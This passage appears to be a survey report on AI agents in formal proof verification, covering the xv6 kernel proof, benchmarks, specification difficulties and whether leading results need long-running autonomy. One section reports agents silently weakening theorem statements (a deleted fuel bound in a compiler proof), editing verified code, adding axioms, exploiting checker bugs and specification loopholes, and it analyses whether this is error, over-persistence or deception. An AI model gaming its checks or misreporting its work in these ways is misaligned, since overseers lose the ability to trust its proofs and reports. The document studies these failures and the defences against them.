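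The researchers together typed an average of 59 prompts a day, which is much closer supervision than in the Fermat project. Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and a typical one was "finish the consoleintr proof". The long prompts told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. In total, the prompts contained about three times as much text as the paper. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000 in total, not counting rented servers or the researchers' time.

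The agents needed much less help with mechanical work. Any change to the xv6 source code can move addresses throughout the compiled kernel and break many proofs. The project updated to a new version of the code 26 times, and the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, partly because the new code contained an extra check that required a change to the specification. An agent also translated the entire development from Rocq to Lean with far less supervision than the original had needed. The Lean version is about half as long, and the computer checks it about five times as fast.

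### What the researchers designed

Kaashoek and Zeldovich chose the overall method and were heavily involved in designing the proof's layers and the specifications that connect them. A specification states what a piece of code requires and what it guarantees. The agents wrote the proofs and much of the text of the specifications.

The researchers had to step in on the file system, for example. The agents' first specifications described the raw contents of disk blocks, which made them long and easy to break, and the agents could not finish the proofs using them. They succeeded after the researchers made them introduce abstract versions of a file record, a directory and a directory tree. Agents were also poor at deciding who should own shared data, though they could usually complete a proof once someone had decided this.

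When a task was poorly defined, an agent could spend days adding lemmas and cases without getting closer to a proof. The researchers say that each time this happened, they hadn't fully understood the problem themselves. They stopped the agent, discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project, including the file system's recovery from crashes, needed three attempts.

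Agents could do some of the design work by reviewing each other's work. One agent had spent about two days revising a plan for the buffer cache, which holds copies of disk blocks in memory. The researchers asked a second agent to study the failed designs and a third to review the new plan. The agents passed the plan back and forth about ten times in a few hours, finding new problems each time. The first agent then finished the proof in about two hours. The researchers still had to notice that the work was going in circles and set up the review.

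### A proof that failed because the code was wrong

The project found 11 bugs in xv6, 10 in the kernel and 1 in the `grep` program. One of them blocked the proof of `ialloc`, the function that finds a free record on disk for a new file. `ialloc` briefly holds no lock between reserving a record and opening it, so the proof had to show that no other process could interfere with the record in that time.

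The agents could not prove this. The cause was in another function, `iput`, which a process calls when it has finished with a file. The kernel keeps a count in memory of how many users each record has, and `iput` is supposed to free a deleted file's record when the last user leaves. It performed two steps in the wrong order, which allowed the following sequence:

1. Process A is the last user of a deleted file. `iput` marks the record as free on disk but hasn't yet lowered the count, which is still 1.
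2. Process B creates a new file and gets the same record. The count rises to 2.
3. B deletes its file and lowers the count to 1. It doesn't free the record, because it appears not to be the last user.
4. A lowers the count to 0. It has already passed the step that frees records, so it doesn't free this one either.

The record is now marked as in use, but it belongs to no file, and the system can't reuse it until the next reboot. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, because it happens only if B acts in the short interval between A's two steps.

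The agent working on `ialloc` didn't spot the bug, and at different times agents tried to work around it by changing the xv6 code and by adding an axiom. The correct fix was to lower the count before freeing the record. The researchers were initially unsure whether this would break something else in the file system, so they added the fix to the official version of xv6 only after the proof of the whole kernel succeeded with it.

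Another bug appeared only when the agents combined finished proofs. Two parts of the kernel could write to the serial port, and each had a valid proof that it did so safely. But each proof assumed that its own code had exclusive ownership of the port, so the two could not be used together to prove the final theorem. The code did allow both parts to write at the same time, which could overflow the port's buffer. Because the final proof fails if the specifications beneath it conflict, the researchers didn't have to review every specification as carefully as the final theorem's statement.

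### Success rates on other software

Agents do well when someone else has chosen the statement to prove. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its Rocq agent proved 90.3% of a sample of theorems from existing software projects. When a proof fails, the harness shows the model what was left to prove at that point and looks for errors in later parts of the proof. General coding agents had similar success rates but cost more.

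Newer models solve nearly all the tasks in some tests of this kind. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) compares agents on 100 software-verification tasks. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 solved 96 of them, and it solved the other four with an added harness. Claude Opus 5 solved 99 under the benchmark's rules but only 87 under a stricter rule about which axioms a proof may use.

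Whole projects are harder. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 collections of connected code from real software into Lean and tested agents on them. People had reviewed all 2,705 specifications. In one mode, the agents had to write the code and prove that it met every specification. In the other, they received the code and had to write only the proofs. Each run lasted up to 90 minutes.

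| Model | Projects completed, code and proofs | Projects completed, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

The best agent satisfied 87% of the individual specifications when it wrote both code and proofs, but completed only 63% of the projects. Its failures came in clusters. If they had been independent, it would have satisfied all 63 specifications in an average project only about once in 5,000 tries. The clusters often arose because the agent had missed a general fact on which many proofs depended. In nearly all the completed projects, agents had written lemmas that several proofs shared.

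Agents satisfied all 250 specifications when they could write the code themselves, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. In five cases, they replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich generally refused to make this trade and had the agents prove facts about xv6 as it was.

These scores don't show how well current agents would verify a kernel. Stronger models have come out since, and 90 minutes is far less than 102 days. But Ye and colleagues also made the task easier by leaving out concurrent systems, which are the hardest part of xv6, and by giving the agents every specification.

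### Why the specifications needed people

When agents formalize a known theorem, the published proof usually supplies the definitions and lemmas. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents also had thirty years of explanations by other mathematicians. There was no such guide for the xv6 kernel, whose source code shows what each function does but not which facts about the function the rest of the system needs. The agents and researchers had to work out these facts, and the resulting function specifications take up 85,000 lines.

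They often discovered a problem only after trying a proof. A specification might be true but too weak for the code that relied on it. Someone then had to strengthen it and repair every proof the change affected. When the project reached the theorem about `echo hello world`, many specifications turned out too weak, and each round of corrections took about an hour.

A theorem that Rocq accepts can still fall short of what people want. Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that the work was finished. It replied that the theorem about recovering from crashes was still vacuous. The theorem assumed that every reboot restored the disk to its original contents, so it didn't show that any saved file would survive. An agent had recorded this in a design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

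*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to write specifications, using 500 real issues from Python projects. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the issues without a formal specification and 95% when given a correct one. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they covered only part of the required behaviour.

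One issue was a graph whose frame cut off some of the data. The correct specification requires the frame to contain every data point and each side of the frame to touch at least one. Without the second condition, a frame a thousand times too large would also satisfy the specification. Lean would accept a proof that it did, and only someone who knew what the graph was for would recognize the mistake.

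About 265,000 lines of the xv6 development concern the logic, the processor and the execution of programs in general, so a project to verify another RISC-V kernel could probably reuse many of them. Its developers would still have to decide what their kernel should guarantee.

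## When agents change what is being proved

An agent that can't prove a theorem can sometimes prove a weaker one instead. If it edits the statement, a definition the statement uses, the axioms or the program under verification, the proof assistant checks the new version, so the resulting proof may be valid but doesn't prove what people asked for.

A one-shot prover usually receives a fixed statement, so a simple comparison shows whether it changed anything. An agent on a long project writes many of the statements itself and often has good reasons to revise them, but each time it gets stuck, it might make a bad revision. Suppose that, without reporting it, an agent weakens one in every 1,000 statements it gets stuck on. After 500 such statements, the chance that it has done so at least once is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. If nobody checks the work in the meantime, later lemmas may depend on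 the weaker version.

Many such changes, like the false lemmas in the Fermat run, are harmless to the final result. If an agent weakens a lemma in the middle of a project, the final proof either still works or fails. The dangerous changes are those to the final statement, its definitions, the axioms and, for software, the program.

### A compiler proof with a missing bound

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes a February 2026 project in which an agent weakened a statement without telling anyone. CertiCoq compiles programs written in Rocq's own language, and people have proved much of it correct in Rocq. One of its stages gives every intermediate result a name, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)". Experts had spent months on a correctness proof for a related stage, and Paraskevopoulou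 asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to adapt that proof to the naming stage. The work took about 96 hours and produced some 7,800 lines. The model often worked unattended, sometimes for hours.

If a program runs forever, a correct compiler must produce a version that also runs forever. The earlier proof showed this by giving programs "fuel", which they use up as they run. If the original program runs out with n units of fuel, the compiled one runs out with some amount m, where m is at least n. A program that runs forever runs out no matter how much fuel it gets, so its compiled version must run out with arbitrarily large amounts and therefore also runs forever.

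This argument fails for the naming stage because naming can make a program run in fewer steps. Applying one variable to another takes three steps in the original program and two in the compiled one. With two units of fuel, the original runs out but the compiled program finishes, and giving the compiled program more fuel doesn't change that.

The model deleted the requirement that m be at least n and set m to 0 instead of reporting the problem, and Rocq accepted the proof of the new statement. That statement would hold even for a compiler that turned infinite loops into programs that stop, because any program with no fuel runs out immediately.

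The change was discovered only during the proof of the top-level theorem about whole programs, presumably because that proof needed the missing bound. The finished theorem covers only programs that terminate. Paraskevopoulou believes that counting steps differently would repair the argument for infinite loops, but leaves this for later work.

The change was detectable because the weakened lemma was not enough to prove the original top-level theorem. An agent that could also edit the top-level theorem could have weakened it to match.

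### An edited program and a new axiom

In the xv6 project, the bug in `iput` blocked the proof of `ialloc`. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that in one attempt, an agent modified the xv6 code and added an axiom to get around the bug.

These two changes need different checks. The project's automatic build lists the axioms that the top-level theorem depends on. The finished proof uses only three axioms. One is a standard axiom about when two functions are equal, and the other two come with the processor model. If the theorem came to depend on a fourth, it would be easy to notice in the list.

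The edited code would not appear in that list. The xv6 theorem is about whatever kernel the source code compiles to, so after an edit, Rocq checks a theorem about a slightly different kernel. The version history records the edit, but someone has to review the change and judge whether it is justified. Banning code edits wouldn't have solved the problem, since the correct fix for the bug also changed the code.

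Kaashoek and Zeldovich don't say how they noticed what the agent had done. They describe it as one of several failed attempts whose work they discarded.

Agents also weakened specifications to make proofs easier, and redefined concepts in ways that made the guarantees less useful or even empty. This happened early in the project, when a single file held a function's specification, its proof and the definitions behind both. The researchers then put each function's specification and proof in separate files, which made it clearer to agents what they should leave alone but didn't prevent them from changing it.

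### Invalid proofs in training and testing

Training can teach a model to produce invalid proofs. If the reward depends only on whether a checker accepts the output, any output that gets past the checker earns the same reward as a real proof. Meituan encountered this with its open-weight prover. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes outputs that altered the theorem's conditions, relied on axioms the model had invented, or changed the context in which Lean compiled the theorem. Meituan now converts the original statement and the submitted proof into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, and rejects the proof if its theorem doesn't match the original.

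In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) trace at least three proofs by an older model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, to a bug in early versions of Lean. The bug let a tactic report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem. They conclude that models trained by reinforcement learning will "find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, since the model may have hit the bug by chance, but Meituan's experience also supports the claim.

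Statements can also be wrong before a prover starts work on them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, which contained 10,318 problems, many of them duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, they proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample or showing that the hypotheses contradicted each other. Half of these cases were unsound axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. A prover can "solve" a problem by citing an axiom that states the desired result.

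Many of the other warnings concern Lean's conventions for arithmetic. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. A statement that looks right on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean.

One problem in a combinatorics benchmark concerned the smallest period of a sequence, the smallest positive shift that leaves it unchanged. The Lean version required that no smaller number be a period but did not exclude zero. Shifting by zero leaves every sequence unchanged, so no sequence could satisfy the hypotheses, and any conclusion followed from them.

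Such mistakes can move scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that had been impossible to prove as stated. Two small provers had solved none of them, but after the correction one solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, many faulty statements were too weak, and scores fell after people repaired them.

The Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Harmonic's Aristotle found a trivial proof. Aristotle had proved the statement it was given, without changing it.

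Repairing statements can make benchmark scores harder to compare. Meituan found that some official benchmark statements didn't match the original problems, and replaced them with versions its own model had written. This may have made the test fairer, but Meituan's scores don't come from exactly the same test as other companies' scores.

### A flaw in Lean outside the kernel

Trail of Bits' fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a mismatch between two versions of a Lean function that extracts part of a text. The kernel uses the function's logical definition, but there is also a compiled version, which runs faster. For one extreme input, the logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean has a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as proved. By combining the two answers, the researchers could prove that an empty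 text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The kernel worked correctly. The tactic adds trust in the compiler as an extra axiom, and the proof is valid if we accept that axiom. A second kernel would therefore have accepted the proof too. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed part of it about three hours after receiving the report, and the rest within five days.

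Trail of Bits found the flaw by accident while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method. Proof-search agents also use such models, so one could come across a similar flaw while looking for a way around an obstacle.

### What each defence covers

No single check covers all these cases.

| Problem | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The proof uses an extra axiom | The list of axioms; comparator |
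| The agent changed the final theorem or its definitions | Comparator, with a reference copy the agent can't edit |
| The agent weakened an intermediate lemma | The final proof, if it needs the stronger version |
| The proof exploits a bug in the kernel | A second kernel, unless the proof exploits a bug in that one too |
| The agent interfered with the checking | A repeat of the checks outside the agent's reach |
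| The statement was wrong from the start | Someone who knows what it should mean |

*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, combined several of these defences. Teams of Gemini 4 agents looked for programs for future quantum computers that would need fewer resources. For each task, researchers wrote a Lean file that stated what the program had to do and how to calculate its resource use, usually from the number of qubits and the number of times it performed a particular resource-intensive operation. The agents had to supply the program, a figure for its resource use, and proofs that the program did what the file required and that the figure was correct.

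The agents could edit any file in their workspace, so a program outside it ran comparator on every submission, using a frozen copy of the specification. This let teams build on each other's results without reviewing the code by hand. The final programs had costs 2.5 to 290 times lower than earlier ones on four of the five problems, and needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of search on the fifth.

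Some agents submitted candidates that had bypassed the Lean checks in their own workspace. The external verifier and criticism from other teams filtered these out. But agents also found loopholes in the specifications. In one case, they exploited the way the specification counted a type of quantum gate, which lowered the official cost without improving the program. Comparator did not flag this because the agents had left the specification exactly as the researchers wrote it. The researchers and agent teams had to revise the specification.

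A frozen statement therefore needs some way to be corrected. Agents can correct intermediate lemmas themselves, as they did with new cards on Prove2Me, but a person should approve any correction to the final theorem, since it is the only statement that later proofs can't check.

People can also reduce how much there is to read. The xv6 project proved a general theorem whose statement depends on 795 of the project's definitions (6,660 lines), including parts of the logic used in the proof. The project then used this theorem to prove another, that the file system stays consistent. The second theorem's statement depends on only 499 definitions (4,035 lines) and none of that logic. Readers who care only about the file system can skip the rest, but 4,035 lines is still a lot to read carefully, and they also have to read the processor model.

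### Why no tool can settle what a statement means

Comparator needs a trusted formal statement to compare against. Checking that statement the same way would require a second formal statement of what people intended, which would also need checking. At some point, a person has to compare a formal statement with an intention that exists only in ordinary language or in someone's head.

Software can still help with this comparison. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave language models 92 problems with known errors and asked about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The models were best at noticing wrong definitions and missing or extra conditions, and worst at noticing subtle changes of meaning in translation, which are also the hardest errors for people to find.

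Newer models probably do better, but they would have to improve a lot before people could rely on them alone. Such a check raises so many false alarms that it is useful mainly for deciding what to read first. If the same model writes and reviews the statement, it may also make the same mistake about the source both times.

By default, Lean may treat a mistyped variable name as a new variable and accept the file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this setting off. They also recommend marking unsolved problems with a keyword that, unlike `sorry`, doesn't let other proofs cite the statement as if it were proved. These measures make it harder to write or exploit a defective statement by accident, but a statement can pass every such check and still describe the wrong thing.

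### Error, over-persistence or deception

The same change to a statement could result from a mistake, excessive determination to finish, or an intention to mislead. The compiler incident looks suspicious because the model changed the statement silently, and Meituan describes its model's invented axioms as attempts to "fool" the Lean server.

An agent makes a plain mistake if it believes that the new statement is correct or means the same as the old one. In the compiler project, for example, the model's first version of the main theorem left out a condition that the proof needed, and two later gaps in the proof rested on a false assumption that certain variables could never be the same. The model corrected these errors once it understood the problem. They had made its work harder, so it had nothing to gain from them. Deleting the fuel bound was different, because the model did it exactly where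 it was stuck, and the deletion made the proof trivial.

A pattern of convenient changes would be better evidence of intent than a single case, but the finished code isn't enough to establish one. An agent that tries many variants at random keeps those it can prove and abandons the rest, so the mistakes left in the code will tend to make theorems easier even if the agent never intended this. The edit history would show whether it also tried changes that made theorems harder.

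Over-persistence means that the agent knows, or should know, that it is no longer doing the task it was given, but treats finishing as more important. Such an agent has no particular reason to hide what it did, which fits much of the evidence. In the compiler project, the model also wrote a readable comment beside an unfinished proof, explaining why the standard argument for infinite loops fails, and found a counterexample. In the xv6 project, an agent recorded in a design document that the crash theorem was vacuous. We would not expect this from agents that were consistently trying to conceal the problem. But neither agent raised the problem prominently when it first arose, which was when people most needed to know.

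An agent that weakens a theorem is deceptive only if it expects people to mistake the weaker result for the one they wanted and acts to preserve that mistake. Evidence could include written reasoning that states this intent, a final summary that claims a proof of the original theorem, or a false denial when someone asks. None of these accounts reports such evidence. Paraskevopoulou published the full transcripts, so others can look for it, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal why it acted.

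Reinforcement learning makes a model's motives even harder to infer. A model can learn to add axioms because this earned a reward in training, without representing anyone as misled. We can infer little about what the model was trying to do from Meituan's word "fool", which describes the effect on the checker.

An experiment could separate the explanations better than these anecdotes can. Researchers could give agents true theorems and slightly altered, false versions, for which the right response is to report that the statement can't be proved. They could vary whether the agent has an approved way to report failure and whether it expects anyone to check the statement, then ask it to list any changes it made to the statement.

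- If the changes are plain mistakes, expecting a check should make little difference, and the agent should correct them once someone points them out.
- If the agent is over-persistent, an approved way to report failure should make the changes rarer, and the list should mention those that remain.
- If the agent is deceptive, it should make more changes when it expects nobody to check, and leave them off the list.

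An over-persistent agent might also make fewer changes to what is being proved when it expects a check, because a rejected proof doesn't finish the task. The list of changes would therefore be the most informative part.

Comparator rejects an altered theorem whatever caused the agent to alter it. The cause matters more when people depend on what agents tell them. Someone who can't read Lean may rely on an agent to translate the final statement into ordinary language, and the xv6 researchers relied on an agent to tell them whether the proof was finished. A second agent can catch an honest mistake in such an account, and clearer instructions may be enough to make an over-persistent agent report its changes. If agents were deceptive, people would need to check the account themselves or use a system they had separate reasons to trust to check it.

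## Does leading formal reasoning depend on long-running autonomy?

Nearly every large result so far came from a system that ran for more than a day, and several ran for weeks. The claim that AI needs long-running autonomy to do formal reasoning at the highest level could mean that the project has to run for a long time, that each agent does, or that the system has to decide for itself what to prove next. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

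The table compares the main cases, including one that began as a search for a new theorem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal model proved in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations allow a smoothly forced fluid to reach unlimited speeds in a finite time.

| Case | Duration | Agents | Human input | Who fixed the main statements | Cost | Checks |
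|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems, Seed-Prover 1.5 | Up to 53 hours each | Many short runs | None reported during the search | People | $300 or more each | Lean |
| Putnam A5, Numina-Lean-Agent | 34 hours | Mostly one at a time | Strategy, after failed attempts | People | $1,000 | Lean |
| Erdős problems, AlphaProof Nexus | Up to 48 hours each in the comparison runs | Several in parallel | Corrections to two statements | People | A few hundred dollars per solution | Lean; experts read the statements |
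| Sphere packing, 8 dimensions | 5 days | Undisclosed | Blueprint, 20,000 lines of code | People | Undisclosed | Lean; human team |
| Sphere packing, 24 dimensions | 2 weeks | Undisclosed | The paper, probably earlier code | People and Gauss | Undisclosed | Lean; human team |
| Combinatorics textbook | 1 week | Hundreds | Changes to prompts and roles | Agents | $100,000 | Lean; agents compared statements with the book |
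| Erdős–Graham paper, LeanMarathon | 3 days | 58 workers | The paper and target theorems | People | $257 | Lean; agent review |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Dozens | Published proof, earlier code, comments on priorities | People | $300,000 for output | Full rebuild, comparator, second kernel |
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem | 48 hours | Usually up to 12, plus an orchestrator | Sources and skill files | Agents, then frozen | Subscriptions | Lean; agent audits |
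| xv6 | 102 days | Up to 8 sessions at once | 6,058 prompts | People and agents | Under $3,000 in subscriptions | Rocq; list of axioms |
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours, then 17 for Lean | About 10,000 at once | Choice of problem, redirection of groups | Official problem | $6.5 million for output | Lean |

The costs are rough estimates. The Navier–Stokes figure applies the price used for the Fermat estimate, $50 per million output tokens, to 130 billion tokens, because OpenAI's model has no public price. Jiang and colleagues also warn that benchmark scores, finished projects and research claims are different achievements, not levels on a single scale. The table therefore can't be used to rank the systems, but it does show that long runs aren't always independent, since the xv6 project lasted longest and had by far the most human prompts.

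### How long the project has to last

Single theorems often don't take days. LEAP's slowest problem in the 2025 Putnam competition took two hours. Large formalizations need far more work, but the number of days also depends on how many agents share it. Dozens of Fermat agents wrote six billion tokens in eleven days, which would have taken one agent almost two years at a constant 100 tokens a second.

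Adding agents can't shorten a project indefinitely, because some steps have to wait for others. In Lean, one agent can prove a theorem while another is still proving its lemmas, but only once those lemmas have been stated. In LeanMarathon's three-day run on the Erdős–Graham paper, the longest chain of agent work took 11.6 hours, so with enough agents and no waiting, the run might have finished in about half a day.

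Large projects therefore have to continue until a great deal of work is done, and each agent has to preserve its results for the next. The evidence doesn't show that the work has to take days.

### How long each agent has to last

*AutoformBench* provides the most relevant measurements. Each task gives an agent up to $200 to prove a theorem that experts have stated in Lean. The agent can edit files, run Lean and search Mathlib. When the conversation nearly fills the model's context window, the harness has the same model summarize it, and the agent continues with only the summary and its files.

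The scores below are out of 341 tasks. The middle column counts those that the model solved before its first summary.

| Model | Solved in first context window | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 281 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 176 | 201 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79 | 180 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96 | 179 |
| Kimi K3 | 79 | 165 |
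| Claude Sonnet 5 | 106 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 |

The best model never needed a second context window for a task it solved. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved more than half of its tasks after losing its original conversation, and solved one fewer task overall than Claude Fable 5. An agent can evidently continue from files and a summary, so it doesn't need a continuous memory of its reasoning.

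This comparison is limited because a context window can hold a lot of work, and the budget for the expensive models may have run out before they filled a second one. The middle column also doesn't measure how well a model would have done with many separate short sessions and the same total budget.

Some interaction is clearly necessary. On the 230 tasks with a single missing proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 as an agent but only 6 when it had to answer in one output. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 148 as an agent and 3 in one output. Most of this difference comes from Lean's feedback. On a sample of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools. It solved 4 when it could edit files and search Mathlib but not run Lean. Removing only the Mathlib search tool made almost no difference.

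Agents need to respond to Lean's feedback, but there is little evidence that a single agent must stay coherent for days. Meta's textbook project and Seed-Prover 1.5 both relied on many short runs, while AutoformBot's orchestrator got worse during its long conversation.

### Who chooses the subgoals

The benchmark's tasks fix the theorem but leave most of the planning to the model. In GPT-6 Astra's 281 accepted solutions, 94% of the code that the final proofs depended on was in definitions and lemmas the model had added. The median solution used 24 of these additions, and nearly three-quarters introduced new definitions.

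The models also differ most here. The more code Astra needed for a task, the fewer of the other models solved it (correlation −0.84). Astra solved 66 tasks that no other model did, and missed only one that another model solved. Its ability to build the missing theory set it apart.

Repeated attempts did little to make up for a lack of this ability. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the 72-task sample three times, and the three runs together solved 45 tasks, one more than the best single run. It usually succeeded or failed on the same tasks each time.

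People can choose the subgoals instead, as they largely did for xv6 and for Gauss's formalization of the strong prime number theorem, so a very large result doesn't strictly require a system that plans for itself. But people plan slowly. The Fermat proof uses 29,511 theorem cards. Even at ten minutes each, writing the statements alone would have taken an expert about two and a half years of full-time work. The project's speed and scale depended on agents that chose nearly all of their own intermediate theorems.

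### The argument for dependence

Someone who thinks that leading formal reasoning depends on long-running agents could argue as follows:

1. The largest results came from runs that lasted for days.
2. Shorter methods have not matched them.
3. The persistence behind those runs lies in the model.
4. Leading formal reasoning therefore depends on models that can persist for days.

The largest results came from long runs. But those runs also used more tokens, more agents and often newer models than shorter ones, so their length may not explain the results.

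Shorter methods have not matched long runs, but hardly anyone has given them a comparable budget. One-shot proving fails badly even on single AutoformBench tasks, and repeating a run adds little. Neither result rules out that a large team of short-lived agents could do as well by sharing their work. A long run is also not enough by itself, since LeanMarathon's earlier version worked for twelve days without proving any of its four targets.

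The weakest premise is that the persistence comes from the model, though some evidence supports it. GPT-5.5 finished both LeanFlow papers without a program to manage its work, while a weaker model didn't. Persistence also helped Claude Code on AutoformBench, but a simpler loop with the same model solved 13 tasks that Claude Code missed, so the overall scores were close, at 211 and 218.

Much of the persistence came from the software running the agents, so a project could continue even when its agents tried to stop. If an AutoformBench agent tried to give up before it had used a tenth of its budget, the harness normally kept it running and sent it the message "You have not worked hard enough on this problem yet." Urban's topology project and the xv6 project also used software that kept prompting the agents to continue.

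### Who did the cutting

A sceptic can argue further that these results needed hardly any long-running autonomy. The systems split the work into small tasks that a proof assistant could check, and they kept their memory in shared files. Cheap models sometimes wrote much of the code, as in Armstrong's projects. On the 129 AutoformBench tasks that every model solved, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically cost about a fifth as much as the median model.

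This is a good answer to the claim that each agent has to run for days, but it doesn't explain where the small tasks came from. A cheap model can prove a lemma in ten minutes only after a person or an agent has stated one that is true, useful and small enough. In the xv6 project, the researchers did much of this work. In LeanMarathon and Armstrong's projects, agents with special roles did it, while the Fermat agents shared it among themselves.

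In the last three cases, dividing the work into smaller tasks shifted the autonomy to planning rather than removing it. Planning doesn't require one long-lived planner, because the Fermat agents could read the current plan from the dependency graph. The system chose its own subgoals for eleven days without any agent having to remember them all.

Most of these projects started from published proofs, so it is unclear how much of the planning was original. In a separate comparison, *AutoformBench* tested whether models need such a source. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the textbook and 200 without it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without it. The models could plan the proofs without reading the book, but the experiment can't show whether they invented the decompositions or recalled them from similar proofs in training.

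### What a specialist adds

If planning and writing Lean are separate skills, a system could use a different model for each. *AIProver* tests this. It starts from Leanstral 1.5 and improves the model and its harness in turn. A coding agent rewrites the harness, using a record of which earlier changes helped. The model then trains in the fixed harness by reinforcement learning.

The reward depends on the theorem statement as well as the proof. If the model's statement is logically equivalent to the correct one, an unfinished proof earns 0.50 and a finished proof earns at least 0.90. A finished proof of an unrelated theorem earns 0.30.

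The test set has 771 theorems with proofs in ordinary language. Most come from the longest proofs in the library of Mizar, another proof assistant, and none had a public Lean version. A solution counts only if Lean accepts a complete proof and two frontier models agree that it states the right theorem. Each system had four attempts.

| System | Without AIProver | With AIProver |
|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 | 15.7% | 36.7% |
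| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.1% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 41.9% | 79.8% |

In the first row, improving the harness alone raised the score to 22.6%, and training the model as well raised it to 36.7%. In the other two rows, the coding agent does the planning and AIProver writes the Lean code.

Together, Claude Code and AIProver solved about 615 of the theorems, including at least nine that neither system solved in its four attempts alone. Separately, Claude Code solved about 323 and AIProver about 283, so they covered at most 606 between them. The number solved only in combination is probably much higher than nine, because both systems must have solved some of the same easy theorems.

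Claude Code got most of this gain without a trained specialist. With Numina-Lean-Agent as the add-on, it solved 72.5%, although each attempt cost $2.03 compared with $1.55 for AIProver. Codex benefited much more from the specialist than from Numina-Lean-Agent, which raised its score only to 44.5%. An open model can also be useful in such a loop without special training, as in the public proving service that *Eureka* (2026) describes.

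At these prices the attempts were presumably short, so the results provide little evidence about long-running autonomy. They do show that a much weaker model can write the Lean if a stronger one plans the work. AIProver scored less than half as much when it had to do both.

### Lean's part in the new theorems

Agents that formalize known mathematics can rely on the theorem being true. In late 2026, AI systems also proved major new theorems, which were released with Lean proofs. The available accounts mostly suggest that the Lean proofs came after the discoveries, so they give little evidence that leading mathematical research depends on long formal searches.

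OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI doesn't mention using Lean in this search. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalize the finished proof and verify it in Lean.

People set the broad direction of the 88-hour run, while the agents worked out the mathematics. OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they assigned separate groups of agents to prove and disprove smoothness. Nearly 100 agents then solved a simpler problem, about fluids without friction, in around 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Later they used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

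The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had separately solved a related problem about frictionless fluids. According to Scientific American, they had explored the mathematics with Anthropic's language models for about a year and verified the proof in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster held back a further result because its Lean verification hadn't finished. The post describes Lean as a kind of time-stamp that lets researchers claim a theorem before writing a readable explanation.

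**VP ≠ VNP** is the theorem that some polynomials, including the permanent of a matrix over ordinary numbers, can't be computed efficiently using only additions and multiplications. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, one internal Claude model discovered the proof, wrote the paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, describes the model as converting its proof into Lean, which suggests that the proof came first. Neither article rules out that Claude tested parts of the argument in Lean along the way.

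OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Formal proofs of the same theorem can differ sixfold in length, so line counts are a poor guide to how much autonomous work a theorem requires.

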